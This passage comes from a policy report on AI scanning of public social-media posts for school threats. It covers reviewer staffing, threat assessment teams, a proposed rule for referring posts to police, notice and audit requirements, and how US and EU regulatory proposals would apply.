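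Staffing is a practical obstacle too. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take more than four reviewers working 40 hours each, which would cost far more than the $18,500 a year that Brazosport paid for its software. Several districts could share a team, but its members would know less about each school. If nobody is on duty at night, a district must either leave alerts until morning or send them to police unread.

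### Threat assessment before a call to police

A threat assessment team gathers information that a reviewer can't get from the post. The team usually includes an administrator, a counselor or psychologist, and a police officer who works with the school. Under the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, a widely used model developed at the University of Virginia, staff interview the student and any witnesses. If the threat was a joke or a moment of anger, they can resolve it with an explanation or an apology. If the threat seems serious, they warn and protect the intended victim, arrange help for the student, and involve police as needed.

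Studies of this approach are encouraging but provide little evidence about whether it prevents attacks. In a randomized trial published in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues compared 20 Virginia schools that used an earlier version of the guidelines with 20 that did not. The trial covered 201 students who had made threats. In schools with the program, the odds that such a student received counseling were about four times as high as in the other schools, and the odds of a long suspension were about a third as high. The trial was much too small to measure an effect on serious violence.

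Moore and colleagues describe a later review of 844 threat cases from 339 schools that used the model. Teams were more likely to judge a threat serious if the student had a history of violence, had access to a weapon or had also talked about self-harm. This finding does not measure how often the teams were right.

In the worked example, suppose a team investigates the 208 alerts that reviewers passed on, which takes 624 hours at three hours per case. If it refers 90 percent of the real threats and 5 percent of the harmless posts to police, they receive about 7 real and 10 false referrals, a precision of about 42 percent. One school police officer told Moore and colleagues that a single threat could occupy five to ten deputies, or about 40 hours of work. At that rate, sending all 208 alerts straight to police could take over 8,000 hours of police work, compared with about 700 for the team's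 17 referrals.

Police would still not hear about 3 of the 10 real threats in the example, because the software, the reviewers and the team would each miss about one. Every added check can screen out real threats as well as false alarms. A district can partly make up for this by having the team keep supporting students it does not refer to police.

The bigger problem is that these teams are designed for students, whereas a scanner of public posts mostly flags other people. A school can't send an adult stranger to the counselor. It can only drop the alert or refer it, so the written standard for referral matters even more. Many schools also have no trained team, and a state police official told Moore and colleagues that most schools could not identify the source of a threat and assess it on their own. An alert may also need technical help. School Security Leadership points out that a report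 of a hacked account can be both a safety concern and an IT problem.

### A written threshold for referral

Moore and colleagues call for a "standard of care", a shared set of steps for judging and responding to threats, but do not set a threshold for calling the police. Their interviews do provide the elements of such a threshold. More than ten interviewees said a threat was more worrying if it named a target, time or place, or if its author seemed to be nearby or had access to weapons. Between five and ten mentioned a personal grievance or admiration for earlier school shooters.

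A district could turn these signs into the following rule:

1. If an attack seems to be under way, or could happen before the team can meet, staff call the police immediately.
2. Otherwise, a post goes to the team if it has a specific target and states or shows either a means of attack or a time. A post that has a target but neither of these goes to a counselor.
3. The team refers the author to police if it finds a specific target, a means, a likely time and credible evidence of intent, such as preparations or a serious grievance. The evidence can come from the inquiry as well as the post.
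4. A post without a target goes no further, unless it suggests that the author may be suicidal, in which case staff try to get the person help.

Suppose a 15-year-old posts on a Sunday evening, "Mr. Hale dies tomorrow, third period," with a photograph of a pistol. The post has a target, a means and a time, and the team can't meet before school starts, so staff call the police at once. While officers look for the student, someone can do a reverse image search. If the photograph is a stock image, the threat is less credible, and police might send two officers to the student's home instead of a tactical unit. They should still go, because a student with a real gun can also use a stock photograph.

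Another student writes after a basketball game, "Coach benched me again, I'm going to kill him lol." This post has a target but no means or time, so a counselor talks to the student the next day. If the counselor learns that the student has been carrying a knife and asking where the coach lives, the case goes to the team, which would probably call the police. Otherwise, the matter ends there. A hunter's picture of a rifle with the caption "Ready for Saturday" has a means and a time but no target, so the reviewer closes the alert.

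The rule will sometimes fail. It would have closed an alert about vague pictures of firearms, such as those the student in Greenville shared before the shooting at his school. It also gives a lot of weight to details, which hoaxers can easily add. Moore and colleagues note that information about particular schools, and sometimes individual students, is fairly easy to find online. Officials therefore also look for signs of a hoax, such as an identical threat against several districts, and some states keep databases of images from earlier threats.

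A district's threshold for calling the police also has little effect if the monitoring company can call them first. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 2 of the 14 school monitoring companies offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact police at their discretion. A district's contract could require the company to follow the district's threshold.

### Notice, appeal and audits

The impact assessment that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would explain how a school notifies families and how they can appeal and correct a wrong record. After a serious failure, such as a false alert that brought the police, the district would notify affected families within a set period, for example 48 to 72 hours.

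If schools notified only people whose alerts got past the reviewer, they would send about 208 notices in the worked example instead of about 10,000. Schools could delay a notice while police investigate a danger, but they would need a deadline so the delay doesn't become permanent. An appeal can correct a file or reverse a suspension, but it comes too late to prevent a visit by armed police. Adults with no connection to the school might have no right to appeal unless the rules included them.

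Audits could help people who never learn that the software flagged them. The Brennan Center wants independent bodies to audit police monitoring continually and publish the results, and wants each department to report on its own monitoring at least every two years. The Federation of American Scientists wants school districts to publish annual figures on false positives, false negatives, complaints and how often staff overrode the software, broken down by race and disability. Districts can record how many alerts were nonissues, as Lawrence, Kansas, has done. False negatives are harder to count, but comparing alerts with tips gives a rough estimate.

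Auditors need records, but Boston's fusion center keeps no central log and doesn't require analysts to formally document their continuing use of accounts under false names. Published statistics can themselves compromise privacy. If a small district reports that it flagged one disabled student last year, classmates may be able to guess who it was.

### How the main packages differ

The proposals disagree most about whether anyone should scan a whole population. *Stop the Chill* (October 2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on Congress to ban AI sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech by any law enforcement agency that receives federal money. Sentiment analysis sorts posts by attitude, such as positive or negative. The ban would target programs like ICE's count of negative references.

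The proposal's effect on threat scanning would depend on its wording. The article lists "threatening" among the labels that such software gives to posts, so a broad definition could cover a scanner that looks only for threats. Congress could avoid this by banning software that scores opinions while allowing searches for explicit threats. The proposal also applies only to law enforcement, so a school superintendent could still use the software, but a district's police chief might not be able to.

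The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates AI according to its use. Since February 2025, it has banned software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A program that scored people as threats from their general posting history might break this rule, but one that flagged explicit threats probably would not. The act also bans most software that infers students' emotions from their faces or voices, though not from the text of their posts.

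Some police software that profiles people or assesses their risk of offending counts as "high-risk" under the act. Its vendors must state its accuracy, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it without relying on it too heavily. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027. The high-risk uses in education include admissions, grading and detecting cheating in exams, but not scanning public posts for threats. Vendors of school scanners could therefore avoid most of these duties, though European privacy law would still apply.

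Platforms can restrict monitoring without new legislation. In 2016, Facebook and Twitter announced rules against using their data for surveillance. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson wrote in 2022 that little was known about how strictly the companies enforced these rules, and that there was no full record of which vendors they had punished. Twitter's decision to cut off ABTShield became public only because a reporter asked about it.

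Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also told the Los Angeles police to stop using Facebook for surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Meta fires a warning shot against police surveillance*. Meta later sued the monitoring company Voyager Labs, accusing it of using fake accounts to copy users' data even after Meta had ordered it to stop. A platform can change its rules at any time without a vote by its users.

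| Proposal or law | Who must follow it | Status | Effect on a scanner of public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care (Moore and colleagues) | Schools and local police | Recommended in 2024 | Allowed, with common steps for judging threats |
| Procurement rules (Federation of American Scientists) | School districts | Recommended in 2026 | Allowed after testing; strict limits on threat scores and weapon detection |
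| Policing principles (Brennan Center) | State and local police | Recommended in 2024 | Mostly forbidden without an existing investigation |
| Sentiment analysis ban (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Police agencies with federal funds | Proposed in 2026 | Forbidden for opinions, unclear for threats |
| Surveillance ordinances | City agencies | In force in some cities | Allowed if the council approves |
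| Platform rules | Companies using platform data | In force | Forbidden for surveillance, but enforcement is uncertain |
| EU AI Act | Vendors and users in the EU | Partly in force | Depends on whether it scores posts or people |

The procurement rules are the most practical starting point for schools, because a district can ask for test results before signing a contract. These rules would not cover a police department that buys the same product. The Brennan Center's principles are better suited to police, who can arrest people and have a record of monitoring protests.

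### Objections about delay and liability

Law enforcement officials told ABC News that limited access to monitoring tools was jeopardizing public safety, Police Magazine reports. About half of the school attackers who used guns in the Secret Service study got them within a day of the attack, so delay is dangerous. That is a good reason to send immediate threats straight to police, but not to send them every alert. While a team investigates a less urgent threat, a school can lock its outside doors or ask for an extra officer, as Moore and colleagues suggest, and do more if new information makes the threat look serious.

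Vendors may object that tests and audits would expose trade secrets or help attackers avoid detection. A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes letting vendors keep their algorithms secret and give sensitive technical details only to regulators. A published false-positive rate does not reveal which phrases the software looks for. Testing could still be a heavy burden for small companies, so the memo suggests that states give them technical help and templates.

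Schools worry about lawsuits whichever choice they make. One state official told Moore and colleagues that a school that publicly commits to monitoring can be blamed if it fails to stop an attack. Schools that overreact can also end up in court, as in Lacey Township and Huntsville. A standard of care could give officials some protection, because they could show they had followed accepted steps even if their decision turned out to be wrong. It could also be used against a school that skipped those steps, particularly a small one that couldn't afford a trained team.

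State law can prevent a district from setting its own threshold. Where schools must report every threat, as in Tennessee until July 2026, a district can't wait for its team to decide whether a threat was a joke.
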